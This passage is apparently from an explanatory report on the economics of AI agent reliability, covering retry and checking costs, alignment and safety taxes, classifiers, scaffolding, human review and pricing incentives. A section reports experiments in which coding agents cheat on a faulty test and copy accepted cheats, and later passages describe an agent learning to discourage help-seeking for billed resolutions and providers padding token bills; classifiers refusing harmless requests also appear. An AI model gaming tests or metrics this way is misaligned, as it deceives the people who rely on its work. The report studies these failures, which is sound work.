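These calculations assume that retries are independent, which METR's data make doubtful. In the worst case for Ergo, it would never solve a task it had already failed, and Opus would solve every task Ergo could. Even then, the buyer could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. This would solve as many tasks as using Opus alone and would cost $6.29 per task instead of $14.10, excluding the cost of checking. It would save money as long as each check cost less than about $23.

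The tenfold gap may not hold for other work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how Amazon charges for stored text, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus also found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought the better result was worth the higher price. This was one run of one job, but the gap in list prices is also less than tenfold, with Opus costing four times as much as Ergo per token read and nearly seven times as much per token written. If Ergo's runs cost a quarter as much as Opus's, the break-even check would fall from 2.8 times the cost of an Opus run to about 2.2 times.

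The length of the task matters more. On another of Amazon's own tests, of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If the tenfold cost gap also held on these tasks, Opus would be cheaper per finished task once checking an attempt cost more than about 37% of an Opus run. Long tasks also take longer to check, so they are where a reliable model has its clearest advantage.

### Whether agents' hourly costs are rising

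The $10 per task-hour in the half-life example is hypothetical, and people disagree about how the real figure is changing. If it rises as agents take on longer tasks, failed attempts will add more to the cost of each finished task.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that the hourly cost of AI agents is probably rising. He used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew as METR spent more on each task. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At each model's "sweet spot", where this cost was lowest, it was about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 for o3.

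Models cost far more near the limit of their abilities, where extra spending brings little improvement. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 at two hours, and o3 cost $350 an hour at an hour and a half. Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that costs are growing exponentially and warned that METR's trend might increasingly show what is possible at any price rather than what is affordable.

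He also cautioned that the chart covered only a few models and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive model. Because the OpenAI models were the most expensive on the chart, this error could account for much of the pattern.

A reply on an AI safety forum estimated the cost of individual runs in METR's records from their tokens and list prices, then divided each cost by what a person would have cost for the same task. Among successful runs at tasks close in length to each model's 50% horizon, the typical run cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend from older to newer models. The reply also tested the effect of companies capping spending on any task at 1/32 of the human cost. The horizon that agents could reach within that cap still doubled about every three months.

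The reply mainly objects that Ord calculated hourly cost by dividing the most that an agent may spend on any one task by the model's 50% horizon. That horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks, so the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing the limit by the shorter horizon therefore makes the hourly cost look too high. GPT-5's successful runs at tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reply estimated that the method overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

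This objection is convincing for ordinary tasks, and Ord's figures are better understood as the budget needed to push a model to its limit. But the reply has its own bias, because agents probably succeed most often at the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs raised the costs of some reasoning models but still showed no upward trend. Both analyses also rely on runs in which METR wanted the best performance and had little reason to save money.

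The models in both are now old, but more recent prices show little sign of a steady rise. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026), a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Opus 5 matched Claude Fable 5 on many tasks at half the running cost.

If a person earns $120 an hour, the reply's figure of 3% of that wage is $3.60 per task-hour. Half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a finished task costs about $7.20 per task-hour, which is only 6% of the person's wage.

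### Compute, checking or damage

On difficult work, failures waste a large share of compute. If failed runs used as much compute as successful ones, they took about 35% of Ergo's compute and 15% of Opus's on Amazon's main test, and about 80% and 40% on the very long tasks.

For most buyers, though, wasted compute is the smaller part of the loss. Take a 4-hour task at the invented $10 per task-hour, with an agent that succeeds half the time. On average, it fails once for every task it finishes, and each failure wastes $40 of compute. If checking an attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task, each failure also wastes 48 minutes of their time, or $96. If a shortage raised the price of compute by 50%, the wasted compute would cost $60, still well below the cost of checking.

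Even if compute were free, an agent would still need to be reliable. When each check takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, an agent that succeeds less than a fifth of the time costs more to check than having the person do the work. With a constant failure rate and a 4-hour half-life, the agent's success rate falls to a fifth on tasks of about 9.3 hours. If compute costs $10 per task-hour, the agent stops being worthwhile at 7.3 hours, compared with 14.3 hours if checking were free.

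Damage can easily exceed both. If the checks on the 4-hour task miss one failure in 20 and each missed failure does $5,000 of damage, the average failure does $250 of damage. If nobody can check the work, the agent has to be right almost every time. An agent with a 4-hour half-life would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes if its failure rate were constant, but on tasks of about 12 seconds if *k* were 0.6. Ord considers such estimates very uncertain, because another curve that fits METR's data about as well gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull curve.

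Wasted compute is the main cost of failure when a program can check the work almost for free and mistakes do little harm. This is true of some coding and of many experiments that AI companies run on their own models. But in these cases a cheap model that often fails can also beat a reliable one, as Ergo does when checks cost nothing. A buyer's reasons to pay for reliability are mostly to save people's time and avoid damage, and those reasons would remain if chips became plentiful.

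## Whether alignment is the cheapest way to make AI reliable

Alignment training is one of several ways to deal with failures, along with retries, checking programs, cheaper models and human review. In 2022, it was clearly the best value among them.

### The bargain of 2022

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 to predict the next word of text from the internet, so the model often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When a user asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that a team of about 40 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's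 answers to each of thousands of other prompts, and the researchers used these rankings for the reinforcement learning.

The team trained models of three sizes this way and called them InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of GPT-3, even though it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. It still won 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, which was the cheapest alternative to training. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (in 21% of answers, compared with 41%).

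The extra training took very little compute. The table shows compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day.

| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the rankings | 60 | 1.6% |

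A model needs roughly two calculations per parameter to produce a token, so GPT-3 could write about 15 billion tokens, or 15 million long answers, with the 60 petaflop/s-days used for the largest InstructGPT training run. The smallest InstructGPT needs less than a hundredth as much compute per token, so a provider that switched to it from GPT-3 would soon recover the cost of training, even if it had paid for the largest run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers were making.

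The training also had an "alignment tax," meaning that the models did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training made the declines smaller on every test. The models then beat GPT-3 on common sense but still trailed it in translation and on two reading tests.

People can prefer a model's answers even when the model is less reliable. They liked the smallest InstructGPT's answers better than those of a model of the same size without this fine-tuning, although InstructGPT was slightly less truthful. It was also trained to put helpfulness to the user first, so it usually obeyed harmful instructions. When asked for offensive text, it produced more than GPT-3 did.

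### What has changed since then

The 2022 comparison was between InstructGPT and a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Companies now train nearly all their commercial models to follow instructions, so they have already made the largest saving. They now need to know whether the next million dollars of alignment work would prevent more failures than the same money spent elsewhere, and the 2022 comparison didn't measure that.

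The work given to AI has also changed. More than half of the requests in the 2022 data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where customers mostly want an answer they like. Agents now also repair large programs, where the result has to be correct, and an agent can understand the request perfectly and still get the repair wrong.

Companies have also added reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of thought before answering. This can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reasoning training. It then tested two kinds of safety training on the reasoning model, one with short, direct refusals of harmful requests and one with refusals that included long reasoning.

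| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, which would cost at most $4 at $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of the tax was lost performance. If a buyer could retry each question until the answer was right, with the same chance of success every time, training on reasoned refusals would raise the compute needed for a correct answer by 13%, and training on short ones would almost double it.

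The loss of accuracy varied a lot between models. Training on reasoned refusals lowered one model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science by only 1 percentage point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the first model lost less because the safety examples came from a closely related model and so resembled what it already tended to write.

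### Whether the safety tax is avoidable

Later work supports that suspicion. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models from two families wrote their own safety examples instead of copying a larger model's, and achieved a good balance of safety and reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) attributes the problem more to the training method than to the examples. It found that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, imitating safe answers weakened reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which the parameters that matter most for reasoning are frozen during safety training.

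Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the tax directly. They define it as

safety tax = the larger of 0 and (reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

A model that reasons better after safety training has a tax of zero under this definition, so the measure can't show the negative taxes that optimists hope for.

At each step of training, the method works out which small changes to the model's parameters would most improve safety, and which would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. Writing *s* for the safety change and *r* for the reasoning change,

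corrected *s* = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) × *r*, whenever *s*·*r* is negative

In a model with only two parameters, for example, the change that improves safety fastest might lower the first by 3 and raise the second by 4, while raising the first would improve reasoning. The method would cancel the change to the first parameter and keep the increase of 4 in the second. The model would still become safer, but by less than with the full change. To keep more of the safety change, the method also picks reasoning examples that conflict with it as little as possible.

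Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But the method needs a second model to grade several aspects of each answer, and it trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety examples. The developer therefore avoids a loss of performance partly by using more compute for training. This is worthwhile for a model with many users, because the developer pays for the training once and a loss of performance would affect every task.

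Reviews of this research disagree about how much of the tax will remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss persisted even with methods designed to prevent it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The second view fits the newer results better, though most of those results come from the people who invented the methods being tested.

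Most of these studies measure the cost of teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Even if this training were free, it would do little to prevent the everyday failures that waste compute, such as a coding agent that keeps breaking a customer's program.

### The falling cost of safety classifiers

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and run classifiers, smaller programs that scan conversations and block harmful ones. Classifiers use compute on every request, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for successive designs.

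| Design | Extra compute | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Intermediate version | 50% | Not given |
| Final version | About 1% | 0.05% |

On a $10 million inference bill, the first generation would add $2.37 million and the final version about $100,000. The saving came from a first check that needs very little compute because it uses calculations the model has already made while answering. Only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that needs more compute.

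To a customer, refusing a harmless request is a failure. Out of a million harmless requests, the first generation would refuse about 3,800 and the final version about 500. The final version is therefore both cheaper and more reliable for ordinary users.

The speed of this improvement weakens both the claim that safety must be expensive and the claim that alignment is the cheapest remedy. Classifiers don't make the model itself better aligned, but if engineers can cut the cost of checking by more than 95%, a company may prefer to keep a flawed model and check it.

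### Improving everything except the model

The best detailed evidence on alternatives to training comes from Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) compares the company's own product with the general-purpose models it runs on, using public benchmarks run in March and April 2026.

| Test | Model alone | Full product |
|---|---|---|
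| Editing spreadsheets (400 tasks) | 80.25% | 91.25% |
| Rejecting questions with invented premises (100 questions, two base models) | 91% and 87% | 98% and 97% |
| Answering questions that need tools and web searches (165 questions) | About 60% | 75.2% |

The gains of 7 to about 15 percentage points came without any change to the main model. In the spreadsheet test, better instructions and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) accounted for 9.5 of the 11 points. The other 1.5 came from a separate checking step, in which an ordinary office program recalculated each spreadsheet and a small model compared the results with what the user had asked for.

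Dastidar gives a formula for the effect of such a check. If *p* is the chance that a step is right without checking, the chance with checking is

*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of errors the checker catches, and *r* is the share of those that the system then repairs. For false alarms, *f* is how often the checker flags correct work, and *b* is how often the resulting "repair" breaks it. Leni's checker raised no false alarms, but it caught only 8 of 40 errors, and the system repaired 6 of those. About 10% of the spreadsheets were wrong before the check, so the check raised the share of correct spreadsheets by 10% × 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.5 points.

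A better checker would be worth much more on long tasks. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. Checking every step with Leni's checker would raise this to 65%. A checker that caught 80% of errors would raise it to 82%, with no improvement in the main model.

The system rescued six tasks when one of Leni's small checking models reviewed the spreadsheet edits, but only two when the model that made the edits checked its own work. The small models cost about a tenth as much per call as a leading model, so an independent check can be both cheaper and better. However, these results came from single runs, and the small model was specially trained as well as independent, so either its training or its independence could explain the difference.

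The study is unusually open for a vendor's account of its own product. It corrects the company's earlier score of 77.6% on the third test, which counted the best of several attempts on some questions. But the comparison favors the product. The spreadsheet score for the model alone came from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, and the 60% in the third test is an internal estimate. A buyer who wrote a decent prompt would probably see a smaller gain.

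Leni's results also depend on alignment training that others had already paid for. Scaffolding works because the main model follows the instructions in it, and GPT-3 would have been a poor business analyst with any software around it. The company also trained its small checkers partly on users' decisions to accept, correct or reject its work, which is close to the method behind InstructGPT. Alignment and scaffolding therefore complement each other until the model follows instructions well, after which they become alternative ways of spending the same money.

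More scaffolding doesn't always help. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compares two complete agent systems, one with much more elaborate software than the other. The elaborate system finished 31% of 100 tasks and the simpler one 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 23 tasks for which the researchers recorded more detail, both finished 26%, but the elaborate system typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much peak memory.

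### Retries and routing

Retrying is the simplest alternative, but someone has to recognise the right answer. In Leni's third test, the product answered 75.2% of questions correctly in one attempt, and 83% correctly at least once in several attempts. A company could have gained those extra 8 or so points without changing the model, but only if it had a perfect checker to pick the correct answer from the conflicting ones.

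Routing sends easy steps to cheap models and hard steps to expensive ones. Dastidar estimates that routing added about 4 points to the product's score in the third test while lowering its cost. In the earlier comparison of Amazon's Ergo with Claude Opus 5.5, sending only Ergo's failures to Opus cost less than half as much as using Opus for everything, assuming checks were free. Alignment training can't easily match these savings, because a router can save money as soon as a suitable cheap model exists.

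The cheapest remedy also depends on who pays for it. Suppose $20 million of training would prevent five failures in every 100 tasks, and a checking program that costs 10 cents a task would prevent just as many. Training is cheaper for a provider whose model does more than 200 million tasks before it is replaced. A deployer with a million tasks would pay $100,000 for the checks, and it usually can't retrain the provider's model. Large providers therefore have the best commercial reason to invest in alignment, while most of their customers will buy or build safeguards around the model.

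### Human review

People can catch failures that no program detects, but their time is expensive. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. The agents searched patients' records to decide, for example, whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and gave a confidence level with each answer. The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to divide the cases between the agent and a clinician that still met a target for overall accuracy.

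GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If each review cost $30, a buyer would spend $2,880 less on review per thousand cases with Sonnet 5, even though it was slightly less accurate.

The result suggests that training an agent to flag when it is probably wrong is cheaper than making it right more often. People can then spend their time on the cases that need them. Whether to call this alignment is partly a matter of taste, since most users want an agent to report its uncertainty honestly.

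Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the trade-off between review and error. In a simplified form, the cost of a job is

(agent's decisions × cost of each) + (human decisions × cost of each) + (agent's errors × damage from each)

If an agent makes four of the six decisions in a purchasing job at 10 cents each and a person makes the other two at $5 each, the decisions cost $10.40. If the agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong and each error costs $100, errors add $8 on average, for a total of $18.40. Halving the error rate would save $4, while doubling the price of compute would add only 40 cents.

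The formula also shows that cutting review doesn't always save money. If the agent took over one more decision with the same 2% error rate, the company would save $4.90 and lose an average of $2 to errors. If the error rate were 10%, errors would cost an average of $10 and the company would lose money. A company therefore needs to know which decisions its agent handles badly. Pal and Bhattacharya tested their approach on a large company's records of 251,734 purchases. They estimated how often a simple simulated agent would choose the right next step, and their estimates were, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of the actual rate. The agent only copied the most common past decision, so a language model could be much less predictable.

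### Waiting for a better model

A company could also just wait for the next model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that this works much better for accuracy than for reliability. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Some tasks involved searching the web and working with files, and others handling airline customers' requests. The researchers ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

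| Dimension | What it measures | Progress in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts turn out the same way | Little |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with new wording, faults and formats | Faults and formats cause few problems, but wording often still does |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Confidence levels are more accurate, but in the web and file tasks they separate right answers from wrong ones no better |
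| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations |

If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Smaller models often scored as well as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

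Over the two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. The researchers think confidence levels and rule-following improved more because developers deliberately trained for them. If so, targeted training can fix problems that greater capability alone doesn't fix, and this is the best support here for investing in alignment.

But many of the remaining failures had little to do with what the agent was trying to achieve. The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the researchers attribute to difficulty with precise arithmetic. A calculator would address that problem without changing the agent's goals. The study excludes value alignment from its measures, so it can't show how often agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal.

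### When misalignment causes the failure

Cheating agents are the clearest case of unreliability caused by misalignment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

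When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but accepted cheats also led to more cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open-weight models. A lack of skill can't explain the change, because the agents had been able to follow the rule a moment earlier.

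Retries can rescue an honest agent that makes mistakes, but they make this kind of failure worse. Suppose a company reruns an agent until its code passes every test, but one test is faulty and the agent has a 7% chance of cheating on each attempt. Honest code never passes the faulty test, so the company keeps paying for new attempts until the agent cheats. After ten attempts, there is a 52% chance that the company has accepted code that cheats.

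A better checker can protect customers from cheating, but the agents' rejected work is still wasted. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. After each cheat, the next agent could see it in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents also cheated. Even if the checker rejected all of their work, about a third of the attempts would be wasted.

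Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. If so, training helped remove a failure that retries encourage and checking only partly contains. But this was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

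Even here, cheaper remedies reduced cheating. Agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, agents who saw an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Each of these changes involved only a few words. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

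Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would be cheaper than retraining a model. Hidden tests work if somebody knows the right answer. For a business plan or a long piece of research, there may be no such test, so training the agent not to cheat becomes more valuable.

A company can't use the experiments to estimate how many of its own failures come from cheating, because every task had a deliberately faulty test and most had a planted cheat. In one large experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. A company could estimate its own share by having experts sort a few hundred failed jobs into those where the agent misjudged the work and those where it ignored what the user wanted. If the agent ignored what the user wanted in only 2 of every 40 failures, even perfect alignment would leave the other 38.

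### What expensive compute changes

Higher compute prices make failed attempts more expensive, which seems to favour reliability, but they also make many ways of preventing failures more expensive. For example, an agent uses more compute when it reasons for longer before acting or runs more checks on its work.

Suppose a quick agent uses $2 of compute per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a careful one uses $3 and succeeds 80% of the time. Having a person check each attempt costs another $3. The cost of a finished task is the combined cost of an attempt and its check, divided by the chance of success.

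| Price of compute | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | $8.33 | $7.50 |
| Doubled | $11.67 | $11.25 |
| Tripled | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Quadrupled | $18.33 | $18.75 |

The careful agent is better when compute is cheap because it saves people's time. When compute becomes expensive enough, the quick agent is better, because the extra reasoning raises compute use by half but the success rate by only a third. If the careful agent succeeded 95% of the time, it would be cheaper whatever the price of compute. So a chip shortage favours extra reasoning only if the reasoning saves more compute than it uses.

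Extra reasoning can make an agent less reliable. In Leni's test of invented premises, strong models did worse when they reasoned for longer. Dastidar thinks they used the extra compute to build an answer on the false premise instead of questioning it.

Alignment training needn't make each attempt more expensive, but the training itself uses compute. If it takes 100,000 chip-hours, it saves money at any price of compute if it later saves 150,000, and loses money at any price if it saves only 80,000. The price matters when there are costs or savings other than compute. For example, if training with a net saving of 50,000 chip-hours also needs $400,000 of researchers' time, it saves money only if a chip-hour costs more than $8.

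When training mainly saves people's time, however, higher chip prices make it less profitable. If 100,000 chip-hours of training save 4,000 hours of checking at $120 an hour, the company gains $280,000 when chips cost $2 an hour and loses money when they cost more than $4.80 an hour. For most buyers, people's time is a larger part of the cost of failure than compute is. A chip shortage could therefore make some alignment work less profitable, even though it makes every failed attempt more expensive.

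## Whether profit leads firms to invest enough

Training an AI system to fail less often lowers costs, but customers, competitors or the public may get most of the benefit instead of the company that did the training. Whether profit leads companies to do enough alignment work therefore depends on who pays when an attempt fails, which depends first on how the provider charges for its product.

### Who pays for a failed attempt

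Providers can charge by the token, by flat subscription or by result. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* defines per-result pricing as an arrangement in which customers pay only when an agent completes a defined task or achieves a result set out in the contract.

Suppose a customer has 100 tasks a month and reruns each one until it succeeds, and each attempt uses $1 of compute. If half of all attempts succeed, the provider takes in $400 a month under each of the prices in the table.

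| Pricing | Provider's profit at 50% success | Provider's profit at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| By the token, at $2 per attempt | $200 | $125 |
| Flat fee of $400 a month | $200 | $275 |
| By result, at $4 per finished task | $200 | $275 |

The customer needs 200 attempts at the lower success rate and 125 at the higher one, so better reliability saves $75 of compute. Under token billing, the provider also loses $150 of revenue, and the customer would have to submit 60% more tasks to restore the provider's profit. With a flat fee or a price per result, the provider keeps the whole saving.

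If a customer abandons a task after one failure, a provider paid by result loses the $4 at once, but a provider charging a flat fee saves the compute for the remaining attempts and loses nothing until the customer cancels.

Failed runs can account for a larger share of an AI agent's token bill than of its runs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared ways of connecting agents to their tools. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, while the median completed run used 81,510. If those runs were typical, an agent that failed a fifth of the time would use 36% of its input tokens on failures. But all the runs were of the same software task, and evidence from other tests suggests that failed and successful runs usually cost about the same.

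Customers can pay for refusals too. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Streaming refusals*, they pay for whatever Claude wrote before it refused. The seller can bear some of the cost instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a credit for customers whose request Claude Fable 5 refuses. If they immediately send the same conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, they don't pay again to store the part that Fable had already processed.

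Token billing also gives a dishonest provider a reason to inflate the bill. The customer sees the answer and the charge, but only the provider sees how the model produced the answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four and charge twice as much. The paper proposes charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves.

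A provider could also make answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five hidden ways to do this, and all of them raised the bill substantially while leaving the answers about as useful. It also describes how a customer can detect the padding by adding a similar instruction to write more. An answer the provider has already padded grows less than an unpadded one would. Both papers describe what a provider could do, and a provider that got caught would risk losing its customers. But even an honest provider earns less, at least in the short term, when its agents become more concise.

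Token billing will probably last, because nobody can predict well how many tokens an agent will need. Bai and colleagues found that models could roughly identify which tasks would be expensive, but not accurately enough for a provider to quote a safe fixed price. A provider that charges by result bears that uncertainty itself.

*Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom, a software company, charged $0.99 for each conversation its customer-service agent, Fin, resolved, although it expected each resolution to cost $1.21. If Fin resolved half of its conversations (an invented figure), each attempt cost about 60 cents. Raising the resolution rate to 75% would have lowered the cost per resolution to 81 cents and turned a 22-cent loss into an 18-cent profit. A model that cost a third less to run would have had the same effect.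 Per-result pricing therefore rewards a provider as much for making attempts cheaper as for making them more reliable.

How a company defines a result also matters. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore earns $0.99 when a frustrated customer reads a useless answer and closes the window, but nothing when the customer asks for a person. It drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and Fin hands customers to a person, free of charge, when it detects frustration. Still, an agent trained to maximise billed resolutions could learn to discourage people from asking for help, which would be reward hacking.

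Analysts warn that per-result pricing has spread faster than the standards it depends on, according to TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey in which only 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun to offer it to some major customers for work such as customer support.

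### Why competing deployers pay for safety

A provider that loses money on a more reliable model at today's prices can try to negotiate a higher price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this bargaining into a mathematical model. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the deployer pays for these in fines or lost reputation. Both sides can buy extra safety training, which here means the kinds of alignment training that teach a model to avoid toxic answers, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. They act in this order:

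1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each deployer over the price of access.
3. Each deployer decides how much training of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

If a deployer's system has had *k* units of training in total, accidents and training together cost the deployer

*Ab*/*k*^*β* + *λk*

More training lowers the first term and raises the second. The deployer stops when another unit of training costs as much as the accidents it prevents, which gives a target of

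*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k*ₘ is the total amount of training the deployer wants its system to have, including what the provider has done.
- *β* is how quickly accidents fall with training. If *β* is 1, doubling the training halves them.
- *b* is the accident cost per unit of output when the system has had one unit of training, leaving out any cost that training can't remove.
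- *A* is how much profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one.
- *λ* is the price of a unit of training.

Suppose *β* is 1, *Ab* is $100,000 and training costs $1,000 a unit. The target is then the square root of 100, or 10 units. The deployer pays $10,000 for training and expects to lose $10,000 to accidents, for a total of $20,000. With either 5 or 20 units, the total would be $25,000.

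Competition affects the target through *A*, which depends on the number of deployers, *N*, and on how easily customers can substitute one deployer's product for another's. Substitutability, *γ*, runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

*A* = *Mq* × 2(2 + *γ*(*N* − 2)) / [(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*N* − 1))]

Here *M* is the size of the market and *Mq* is each deployer's output. With five deployers and a substitutability of 0.5, *A* is about 1.17 times output. If one of the five cuts the total cost of its current output by $1, the benefits and losses are as follows.

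| Who is affected | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The deployer that cut its costs | +$1.17 |
| Its four rivals together | −$0.67 |
| The industry as a whole | +$0.50 |
| Customers, through lower prices | +$0.75 |
| Industry and customers together | +$1.25 |

The deployer gains more than the dollar it saved because its rivals cut back when it expands. It ignores its rivals' losses, so it invests more than would maximise the industry's profit. The target grows with the square root of *A* when *β* is 1, and the square root of 1.17/0.50 is about 1.53, so each deployer buys about 53% more training than would be best for the industry, or 10 units instead of 6.5.

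Customers benefit from the lower prices. If their gains count too, the best investment is about 10.4 units, so the deployers fall only about 3% short. With eight or more deployers at the same substitutability, they would invest slightly more than is best for the industry and its customers combined.

Competition also makes each company smaller, which reduces its reason to invest because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Going from two deployers to five in the same market lowers each one's target by about 17%.

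These comparisons leave out accident harm that companies don't pay for, which Tsoy adds in an extension. If the unpaid harm to consumers is as large as the deployer's own accident costs and shrinks just as fast with training, the best investment would be about 13.9 units, and deployers with a target of 10 would invest 28% too little. Competition offsets some of the underinvestment that unpaid harm causes, but it doesn't push companies to invest more as that harm grows.

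### Why the provider may invest too little

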